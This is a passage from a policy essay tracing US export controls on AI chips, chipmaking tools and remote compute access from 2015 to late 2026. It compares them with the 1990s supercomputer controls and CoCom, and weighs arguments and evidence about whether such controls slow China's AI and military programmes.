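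In 2015 the US government refused Intel a licence to supply more processors for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, the world's fastest computer in the public ranking since June 2013. China's National University of Defense Technology had built the machine from about 80,000 Intel processors. That February the Commerce Department also put the university and three supercomputer centres, in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, on the Entity List. The department said it believed Tianhe-2 and an earlier Tianhe machine were being used for work on nuclear explosives. The Cox Committee had feared the same thing in 1999, and neither the committee nor the department's notice offered public evidence. A speed limit on finished computers would not have stopped the sale, because China was importing processors and building the computer itself.

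The Commerce Department added five more Chinese supercomputing organisations to its Entity List in June 2019, including the manufacturer Sugon, and another seven in April 2021. Buyers not on the list could still order the same goods. In October 2022 the government restricted exports of the fastest chips to all buyers in China.

### The rules of October 2022

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones. Developers link thousands of AI chips to train one large model, so the chips need to exchange data quickly. Under the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security released on 7 October 2022, a company needed a licence to send China a chip that reached both a performance limit and a limit on how quickly it could exchange data with other chips. The performance limit was a score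 of 4,800 on the measure now called Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation.

The rule also brought back the term "supercomputer", which the regulations had dropped in the 1990s. It defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. Exporters who knew their goods were going into such a machine in China needed a licence, even for many parts they could otherwise sell freely.

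The government restricted chipmaking equipment at the same time, so that China could not replace the chips it had lost. American citizens and companies also needed permission to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. This applied even if the work involved no American product, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The equipment controls took effect the day the Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule, the restrictions on American staff five days later, and the chip controls later that month. A temporary licence let some manufacturing in China continue if the goods were for use outside China.

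Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they can be shipped to China without passing through the United States. The US government claims authority over these shipments through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to some goods made abroad if the maker used particular American technology, software or equipment. That covers nearly every advanced chip, because the leading factories all depend on American tools and design software. The principle was decades old, but the 2022 controls applied it to advanced chips and supercomputers bound for a whole country.

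### The revision of October 2023

A chip had to reach both limits before it needed a licence, so Nvidia could keep selling in China by slowing the links between its chips. A year later BIS dropped the test of link speed and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the relevant area of the chip. The main control then covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip.

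BIS also brought some less powerful chips under control. For some of these, a company could notify the government before shipping and wait to see whether it objected, much as computer exporters had done under the ten-day notice of the 1998 Act. The government had always raised the computer limits when it revised them in the 1990s, but its first major revision of the chip rules left the main performance threshold unchanged and restricted more products.

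The 2022 controls had applied mainly to China and Macau. BIS had since seen Chinese organisations obtain restricted goods through other places, so the new rules also extended the licence requirement to about 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), officials would normally approve sales to most of these countries but refuse sales to Macau and to some two dozen countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia.

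The same presumption of refusal applied to any company headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there. A Chinese company's subsidiary in London therefore needed a licence that a British company there did not. The 1996 tiers had depended mainly on where the computer was going, but exporters now also had to find out who owned the customer.

### Chipmaking tools and memory

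Stephen Bryen once advised denying the Soviet Union the tools for building computers, and the equipment controls apply that advice to China. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, each with its own machine. Lithography scanners, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, are among the most important of these machines. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of scanners, and Japanese firms supply other essential tools.

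US controls alone would have had the same weakness as supercomputer controls without Japan in the 1980s. The Netherlands and Japan added their own limits in 2023, and that October BIS expanded its list of controlled tools, apparently to match theirs, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Each government still made its own licensing decisions, with no CoCom to coordinate them.

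In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed more authority over foreign makers of chipmaking tools in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). American export law usually covers a foreign product only if at least 25 per cent of its content is American, or 10 per cent for the most heavily sanctioned destinations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that the government removed this minimum for certain tools, so a single American chip inside a foreign machine could be enough to require an American licence. Some of the new controls exempted companies from allied countries. BIS also added more than 140 organisations to the Entity List at the same time.

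The December 2024 rules also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked close to the processor. This memory is essential to the most powerful models because slow data delivery limits even a fast AI chip. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and hindering its chip industry. Two of the three main suppliers of this memory are South Korean, so this control also relies on American authority over foreign goods.

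A Chinese company could still try to have its own design made at a factory in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) required chip factories to assume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. They could do so if the designer was on an approved list or met certain criteria, or if an approved packaging company was involved. This made the factory responsible for checking the designer before the chip was finished.

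### The diffusion rule and the 1996 tiers

BIS released the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Like the 1996 computer rules, it covered the whole world and sorted countries by how far the United States trusted them. The most trusted group consisted of the United States and 18 allies. The embargoed countries and Macau were the least trusted, and the government would continue to refuse most sales to them. All other countries faced limits on how many chips they could import.

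Since 1996, South Korea and Taiwan had moved from tier 2 to the group of closest allies. Mexico and Turkey had dropped from tier 1 to the middle group, and Israel and India had risen to it from tier 3. China had dropped from tier 3 to the same group as Iran and North Korea. Poland was in the middle group both times, even though it had joined NATO and the European Union in between.

More importantly, the 1996 rules limited the speed of each machine, while the diffusion rule limited total computing power. Under the 1996 rules, a tier 3 bank could buy any number of computers below the threshold. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* gives the diffusion rule's cap as 50,000 chips for each country in the middle group, which a government could double by reaching an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP were exempt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues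 Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* cites a White House estimate that this equals about 1,700 advanced chips.

Companies that wanted more could apply for approved status. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds. A company from the United States or a close ally could get a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, while a company from the middle group could get approval for particular locations. The rule also restricted the export of unpublished model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. The Pentagon and CSIS reports of 2001 had proposed protecting software instead of hardware, but BIS protected both.

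A cap on quantity partly answers the old objection about clustering, because it limits the total no matter how many small machines a buyer links. It also requires officials to count chips across more than a hundred countries and tell friendly governments how many they may buy. Industry and several of those governments protested. BIS had given exporters 120 days to comply. In May 2025, days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, whereas the 1996 tiers had lasted a decade, with revisions.

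BIS left the diffusion rule's text in the regulations for another 18 months. This confused exporters because the rule had absorbed some older requirements. BIS had to explain in guidance that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences, because that requirement dated from 2023 (summarised in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

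### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia developed a slower chip, the H20, to sell in China under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for this chip too, because Chinese buyers might use it in supercomputers. In July the government said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these chip sales to China. By September Beijing had reportedly told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, as AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) recounts.

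In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip about 18 months behind the company's best, and that the government would take 25 per cent of the sales. The newer Blackwell chips remained banned. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that each chip would travel from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, where officials would inspect it and collect the money as an import duty before it went on to China. The government may have chosen an import duty because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

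The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. Exporters still needed a licence, but officials would now consider each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit is more than four times the level at which a chip needs a licence. The product also had to be on sale in the United States already, so a company could not design a new chip to fit the limits.

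The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for American buyers. Total shipments of a product, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the company had shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each batch. The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely, and the exporter had to give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

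These terms applied only to shipments from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted an H200 for its subsidiary in Singapore, officials would still review the application under a presumption of denial. This limit let the government test and tax the shipments it allowed, but it also meant that a Chinese company could more easily get permission to use the chip at home than abroad.

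BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, but some were for very large quantities. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for about 31 per cent of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of links to the Chinese military.

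Milhollin had wanted suspect Chinese buyers to need a licence for every order. These buyers did need licences, and the government granted them. A licence requirement ensures that officials review a sale, but they can still approve it.

Few of the chips seem to have arrived. About ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s by May 2026, but none had received any. In July, a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Chinese policy was part of the reason. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reported in January that officials in Beijing had told some companies they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

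### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by paying a data centre in Malaysia to run its programs and send back the results over the internet. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because nothing was shipped to the customer. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied about 24 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

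The government restricted the practice the following month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule, unusually, as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Since 19 November 2026, companies anywhere in the world have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from embargoed countries or Macau. By the White House's earlier estimate, that is about 760 advanced chips. Officials add up the computing power of data centres that work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work between sites.

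Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains how the duty to check customers passes along the supply chain. The exporter must find out how the data centre screens its customers and whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the operator cannot or will not answer, the government will assume the exporter knew about the forbidden use. The rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, if the companies report it. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a licence.

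The computer rules of the 1990s also restricted remote use, but only for a small number of machines with known owners. The new rule covers a large commercial service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies, and the government's authority to regulate it is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it such authority, apparently because it thought legislation was needed. The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, but it has not become law.

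The November rule also formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might divert chips to China. Companies with American parents are exempt in those countries if the exporter reports the sale.

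As of December 2026, a German company can buy Nvidia's newest chips for a data centre in Germany without a licence, as long as it does not rent too many of them to Chinese customers. A Malaysian company needs a licence. A Chinese-owned company in either country also needs one and will probably be refused. A company in China might be able to buy H200 chips but not Blackwell chips. The controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory remain in force.

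In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates, but two months later it suspended the change until November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A notice listed in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* has since extended the suspension.

### Congress and the defence bill

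Congress has turned to the annual defence bill, as it did in 1997. Its first recent attempt was the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones for AI chips. Nvidia and the White House opposed the act, and legislators dropped it from the defence law for fiscal year 2026.

Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to put three other measures in the next defence bill. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final text. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and set its own limits on remote access. The version that a House committee approved 42 to 2 in January would also let Congress block an individual licence through a joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export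 bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The 1998 Act gave Congress reports and waiting periods but no such power over individual sales.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a means of tracking exported AI chips. Under the Match Act, which covers chipmaking tools, American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then apply American controls directly to foreign toolmakers. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing some machines already in China, but the revised version would allow this with American permission. Refusing permission could still slow a Chinese factory, because a lithography scanner depends on its maker's engineers much as a Cray did.

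### The two designs compared

The computer rules of the 1990s and the chip rules of 2026 both use performance limits and country groups, but the newer rules cover many more products. In the 1990s, the US government controlled some processors and chipmaking tools, but the disputes were mainly about finished computers. The government now restricts AI chips, whether sold separately or inside a server, as well as the memory they use and the machines needed to make them.

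The United States also claims much wider authority over foreign goods than it used to. In the 1980s and 1990s it had to persuade Japan to refuse a sale of a Japanese computer. It can now order a factory in Taiwan not to supply a Chinese customer, because the factory uses American technology. This partly makes up for the loss of CoCom's veto, as long as the factory needs that technology and Taiwan's government tolerates the order.

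| | Computer rules, 1996 to 2002 | AI chip rules, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit controlled | Mainly the finished computer, by CTP | AI chips and servers containing them, by TPP and performance density; also memory, chipmaking tools and large-scale remote access |
| Country groups | Four tiers, reduced to three in 2001 | Licences for about 45 countries, with the strictest terms for embargoed ones and companies based there |
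| Caps on quantity | None | H200-class shipments to China limited to half of American shipments of the same product |
| Who screens the buyer | The exporter, with a ten-day government review for many tier 3 sales from 1998 | The government when it reviews a licence; also exporters, chip factories and data centres |
| Changes | Five increases in the thresholds in about six years | Seven major rules in about four years, one of them never enforced |
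| Government share of sales | None | 25 per cent of H200 sales to China |

The seven rules are those of October 2022, October 2023, December 2024, January 2025 (two), January 2026 and November 2026. Some tightened the controls and others loosened them, whereas the increases of the 1990s all loosened them. BIS has kept the main licensing limit at a TPP of 4,800 since 2022, while Nvidia's best chips have become many times faster. The limit is still far above the performance of office computers, unlike the thresholds of the 1990s, so the government has been able to keep it and argue about which chips above it China may have.

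## What each side now takes from the 1990s

Writers today mostly cite the 1990s computer controls to argue against the AI chip controls. James Lewis's *H200* makes the most direct comparison. He republished the essay during the argument over selling Nvidia's H200 to China, and the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) carries a version of it. Lewis thinks the MTOPS limits failed because buyers could combine chips that fell below them, and because chips improved so quickly that officials had to keep raising the limits. He adds that the limits encouraged China to build its own chip industry, now the third largest by production, and he expects the AI chip controls to do the same.

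The record supports the first part of this argument. The civilian threshold for China rose 27-fold in about six years, and by 2001 the US government was citing clusters of personal computers as a reason to raise it. But Lewis offers no evidence that the limits caused China to invest in chips, and the dates do not fit that claim well. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, an essay in favour of the controls, traces China's campaign for semiconductor self-sufficiency to 2014, eight years after the United States stopped using MTOPS. Civilian buyers in China had been able to import most processors without a licence since 2003.

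Lewis concedes that controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and its products less capable, but not by enough to give the United States an advantage. Goodman and colleagues had counted the same effect as success. The two sides therefore disagree about how much delay the controls cause and how much they cost American firms, neither of which can be measured by listing past failures. Supporters have not settled the question either. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that analysts hail the controls one moment and condemn them the next, without a clear measure of success.

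The argument about foreign availability has also returned. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* contrasts the Biden administration's fixed limit with a "sliding scale", under which Nvidia could sell China better chips as Chinese chips improved. The Trump administration argues that under a fixed limit, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will take over the Chinese market as soon as its chips match the best ones the limit allows. The sliding scale is close to the Stanford method, which put the lowest sensible threshold at the level of the best machine that buyers could get anyway.

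Applied strictly, though, a sliding scale would not have cleared the H200 for export in December 2025. According to Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei's own plans included no chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027. The government relaxed a limit before the competing product existed, as it had with Itanium servers in 2002.

### Two readings of CoCom

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, look further back, to CoCom, and find three problems that they expect to recur: the list of controlled goods grew, the goods leaked to the targeted countries, and the allies quarrelled. CoCom's members had meant to restrict only military technology, but a modern army draws on the whole economy, and each crisis brought demands for more restrictions. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that it was a daily struggle to keep the chip controls narrow while the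 Pentagon and other agencies pushed to widen them.

The computer thresholds of the 1990s do not follow this pattern. Every major revision after 1991 loosened them, most likely because the United States then had no rival comparable to the Soviet Union. Many in Washington now see China as such a rival, so the growth of the chip rules between 2022 and early 2025 looks more like CoCom than like the MTOPS controls of the 1990s.

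Lind and Mastanduno quote a CIA official who said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The Defense Department calculated that such acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. These figures seem to contradict the Stanford researchers, who knew of few successful covert purchases of supercomputers. Both accounts may be right, because chips and blueprints are far easier to smuggle than a Cray supercomputer.

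In Lind and Mastanduno's view, the Soviet Union was held back mainly by its own economy. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process. Managers at one chemical plant made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and the number of turns.

Other historians judge CoCom more favourably. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". They too describe Soviet waste, with a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Olympic committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, credits the controls with a critical part in the West's victory. Yet all three expect less from controls on China, which trades widely and can retaliate. So even the favourable reading of CoCom gives limited support to the chip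 controls, and defenders of the chip controls rely more on what is different about AI.

McGuire makes the fullest case of this kind, arguing that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, which leaves computing power as America's one large advantage. At the end of 2025 the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. He calculated that even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, they would provide about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027.

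The three premises of the 1995 Stanford study are a fairer test of this case than any analogy: important work needs the machines, a rival is able to do that work, and governments can control the machines.

### What the Chinese military wants

The evidence of Chinese military demand is better now than what the Cox Committee had in 1999. WireScreen, a firm that researches Chinese companies, reviewed about 3,800 Chinese procurement records for advanced chips and computing. It found about 500 cases of military units seeking Nvidia products between 2019 and 2025. Rob Thubron reports in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that the units' work included nuclear explosion simulations, war games, cyber operations and weapons research.

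The records do not prove that every purchase succeeded, and some date from before October 2022, when the chips were still legal to sell. More recent cases show the intention more clearly. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reported that a university on the American export blacklist, with close ties to the military, had bought H200s that October. A week later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission told Congress that China's military was seeking Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

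However, the quantities are small, and many requests were for a single eight-chip server or for rented time. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that 23 Chinese companies listed as Nvidia partners had won contracts since 2022 to supply blacklisted buyers with military ties. The average contract was worth about $250,000, and the records did not show whether every deal included Nvidia products. Nvidia told the publication that China had millions of its own chips, "more than enough for every military use". Nvidia has a commercial interest in making that claim, but even a much smaller domestic supply would cover orders of this size if the army had priority.

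Some of the work does not need restricted chips. One cybersecurity unit wanted servers to run Hashcat, a program that guesses passwords. That work can be divided among ordinary processors, as can the codebreaking that the Stanford study had rejected as a reason for controls. According to a Wall Street Journal review that Lind and Mastanduno cite, the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons bought Nvidia gaming chips, and versions of them were sold openly on Taobao, an online marketplace.

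Analysts told Thubron's sources that even a laboratory's worth of chips could help adapt a published AI model for cyber operations or autonomous weapons. This is concerning, but limiting China's total computing power will not prevent work on this scale. The MTOPS limits had much the same problem with a country's first nuclear weapon, which needed so little computing power that no one could withhold that amount.

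### How near very powerful AI is

The strategic case therefore depends more on the largest AI models, which take tens of thousands of chips to train. If these models will soon give one country a decisive advantage, even a two-year delay could matter enormously. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the government in April 2025 that powerful AI might emerge by 2027, so controls would do the most good immediately. Dmitri Alperovitch told a House committee in April 2026 that the first country whose AI systems could meaningfully speed up their own improvement might gain a lead that others could never close.

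Commercial interests are more divided than they were in the 1990s, when the computer industry lobbied for looser limits. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would buy them, so both have a commercial stake in the debate over how much the chips matter.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) takes the opposite view of the timing. It argues that AI progress has reached a plateau and that leading models have become hard to tell apart. A strict blockade might make sense, it says, if superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) were imminent. Without that prospect, it argues, there is little reason to shut American firms out of the world's largest chip market, and it cites Lewis on how often such controls have backfired.

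The plateau did not last the year. When the ARC Prize Foundation released its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 per cent on the standard version, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was also made with AI that month. The condition on which the Brookings argument depended now looks much weaker than it did in February, though none of this shows that superintelligence is close.

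According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, the value of today's chip controls depends on whether transformative AI is two or three years away or at least a decade away. In a decade, China would have time to build a chip industry that made the controls irrelevant. The case for these controls therefore depends on very powerful AI arriving fairly soon, whereas the case for the MTOPS limits rested on weapons that already existed.

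### Whether China can use the chips

The Stanford study's second premise is the easiest to settle, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could plainly make good use of more chips. In the 1990s even the Cox Committee thought Chinese software lagged behind Chinese hardware. By July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), standard tests showed no significant gap in ability between Chinese and American models, despite the controls.

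China wastes some of its AI chips. AI Frontiers cites media reports that as many as 80 per cent might be unused, many of them in badly run data centres that state-owned firms had built. Galeev and Sastry compare this with the Soviet ministries that bid against one another for computers. But the waste comes from poor organisation, and the leading Chinese companies do not seem to have that problem. Much less is known about the military, because procurement records list a unit's orders without showing what it managed to build.

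Both sides can cite China's technical skill. Denying chips to a country that could not use them would achieve nothing, so China's ability to use them makes the case for control stronger than it was in 1999. But Chinese engineers can design substitutes and get more out of weaker chips. Lind and Mastanduno quote an estimate that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's slower H800 chips to do the work of 1,000 H100s. Buying that many is expensive, but a large company can afford it.

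### Chips, factories and data centres

By the standards of the Stanford study, a single AI chip is close to uncontrollable. Manufacturers in 1995 expected to lose track of a computer model after several thousand machines at most, whereas Nvidia expected to make four to five million AI chips in 2025. These chips pass through dealers and server makers, and a smuggler can carry several in a shoebox. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume officials can check who uses a chip, detect when it is diverted through other countries and stop buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide no way to do any of this.

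Chip production is much easier to watch. A few companies design the best chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. An EUV machine is the size of a bus and costs about $250 million. Like an old Cray, it has few possible buyers, and its maker knows them all. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reports that no EUV machine has gone to China since 2019.

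Some people who otherwise disagree share this view. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* calls the chip controls a failure but supports keeping the limits on chipmaking tools, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." AI Frontiers likewise finds that the tool controls slowed Chinese chipmaking considerably, while the chip controls did not stop Chinese companies from producing competitive models. The tool controls still allow sales of older ASML machines to most Chinese buyers, and Fedasiuk and Torres warn that these machines have brought Huawei close to making AI chips by the millions. But McGuire's generous forecast had already allowed for two million in 2026, so the warning does not overturn his comparison with Nvidia.

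Large data centres are also hard to hide and hard to assemble from smuggled parts. In late 2025 the largest, built by xAI in Memphis, had the computing power of about 275,000 H200s. A thousand smuggled H200s would have been less than half of one per cent of that. In the 1990s, by contrast, one diverted machine could do a weapons laboratory's whole calculation. It would also be hard for a developer to borrow the public's computers, as Juno proposed to do in 2001. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges that training large models across many home computers will probably never be practical.

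But some leaks have been very large. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a finished chip) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. Deceiving one factory did more damage than years of smuggling by hand could have. *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* (The Indian Express, November 2026) described a study that found numerical traces in Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

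Defenders reply that controls only have to make evasion costly and keep it small, as the analyst Rasser puts it in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. By that standard, the best evidence that controls work comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been his problem and that bans on advanced chips were. When Washington restricted remote access in November 2026, Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Chinese executives might exaggerate a shortage to explain poor results, but they have little reason to signal to Washington that its policy is working.

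It is less certain how much of the shortage the controls caused. In CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Gregory Allen told Congress that without the controls, the first cluster of a million chips might well have been in China. McGuire says American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, chiefly because the Chinese could not get chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites limited capital. If that is right, Chinese companies would have lagged somewhat even in an open market.

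The third premise therefore holds for large amounts of computing but not for small orders. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant "controllable factor" in the contest with China, which is a reasonable description of the hundred thousand chips in a leading data centre but not of the eight in an army laboratory.

### How much computing an ability needs

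A particular weapons calculation needs a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic, so as ordinary computers improved, they could handle more of the applications the MTOPS limits were meant to protect. AI developers have no fixed requirement and use all the computing they can get, because larger training runs have tended to produce better models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. McGuire puts the growth in computing for the largest training runs at 4.2 times a year since 2018. A country with few chips can therefore fall further behind even while its own supply grows.

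However, the computing needed for a given ability falls very quickly, a trend the Stanford study had found on a smaller scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency in AI improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if training a model takes 100,000 chips today, training an equally able one in the same amount of time would take about 17,000 chips after one year, 2,800 after two and fewer than 500 after three.

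The same estimate suggests roughly how long controls can delay a rival. A rival fixed at one-twentieth of the leading developer's current computing power could match the leader's present model in about 20 months if it learned new methods as they appeared. It would take longer if the leader kept those methods secret, and less time if the rival acquired more chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes this happening when Tencent trained a large model on H20 chips, which were then free of controls. It concludes that efficiency was reducing the advantage the controls were meant to protect.

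Thresholds based on training compute hold up worst. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that governments would need to change them as algorithms and hardware improved. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that they would weaken if progress came from something other than bigger initial training runs. The diffusion rule of January 2025 restricted unpublished models whose training had taken at least 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below this figure, including some that advanced the state of the art. If the rule had survived, it would have missed some of the world's best models within two years, whereas the 7,000-MTOPS threshold of 1996 lasted three and a half years.

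A limit on chips stays useful longer than a limit on training, because more efficient methods help the leader too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that developers with more computing power will probably stay ahead and can use their better models to defend against what others later build. Anthropic's paper emphasizes algorithms but still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers also need chips to run models after training them. According to the Asia Society essay, the Chinese company Zhipu had to limit daily new subscriptions to its coding service to 20 per cent of the earlier number because its servers could not meet demand.

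The value of the controls therefore depends on what the United States fears. If it fears that a rival will have the best AI, or will run AI on a larger scale, a shortage of chips can keep that rival behind for as long as the shortage lasts. If it fears a specific ability, such as breaking into computer networks, the controls delay the danger by perhaps a year or two, after which the rival needs only a small fraction of the chips that ability first required.

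## Whether a performance number can define the machine to be controlled

Since 1991 the US government has used three formulas to decide which computers and chips need an export licence. Each formula turns a product's speed into one score, which exporters and officials compare with a threshold. All three count arithmetic operations, but they differ in which ones they count, and none includes everything that makes a machine useful for weapons work or AI.

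### How CTP rated a computer

An exporter calculated Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) in three steps, which the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) sets out over about six pages. The first step was to find the rate, R, of each computing element, meaning a part of a processor that does arithmetic. For floating-point arithmetic, R was the number of additions or multiplications, whichever was higher, that the element could do in a microsecond. The second step adjusted the rate for word length (WL), the number of binary digits, or bits, in each number:

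Theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

An operation's weight was 1/3 plus its word length in bits divided by 96, so a 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds, and an 8-bit operation as five-twelfths.

The 350-megahertz Pentium II, a common PC processor in 1998, could do one floating-point addition per clock cycle, or 350 million a second, on numbers up to 80 bits long. The adjustment for that length was 1/3 + 80/96, or about 1.167, so the processor's rating was 350 × 1.167, or 408 MTOPS.

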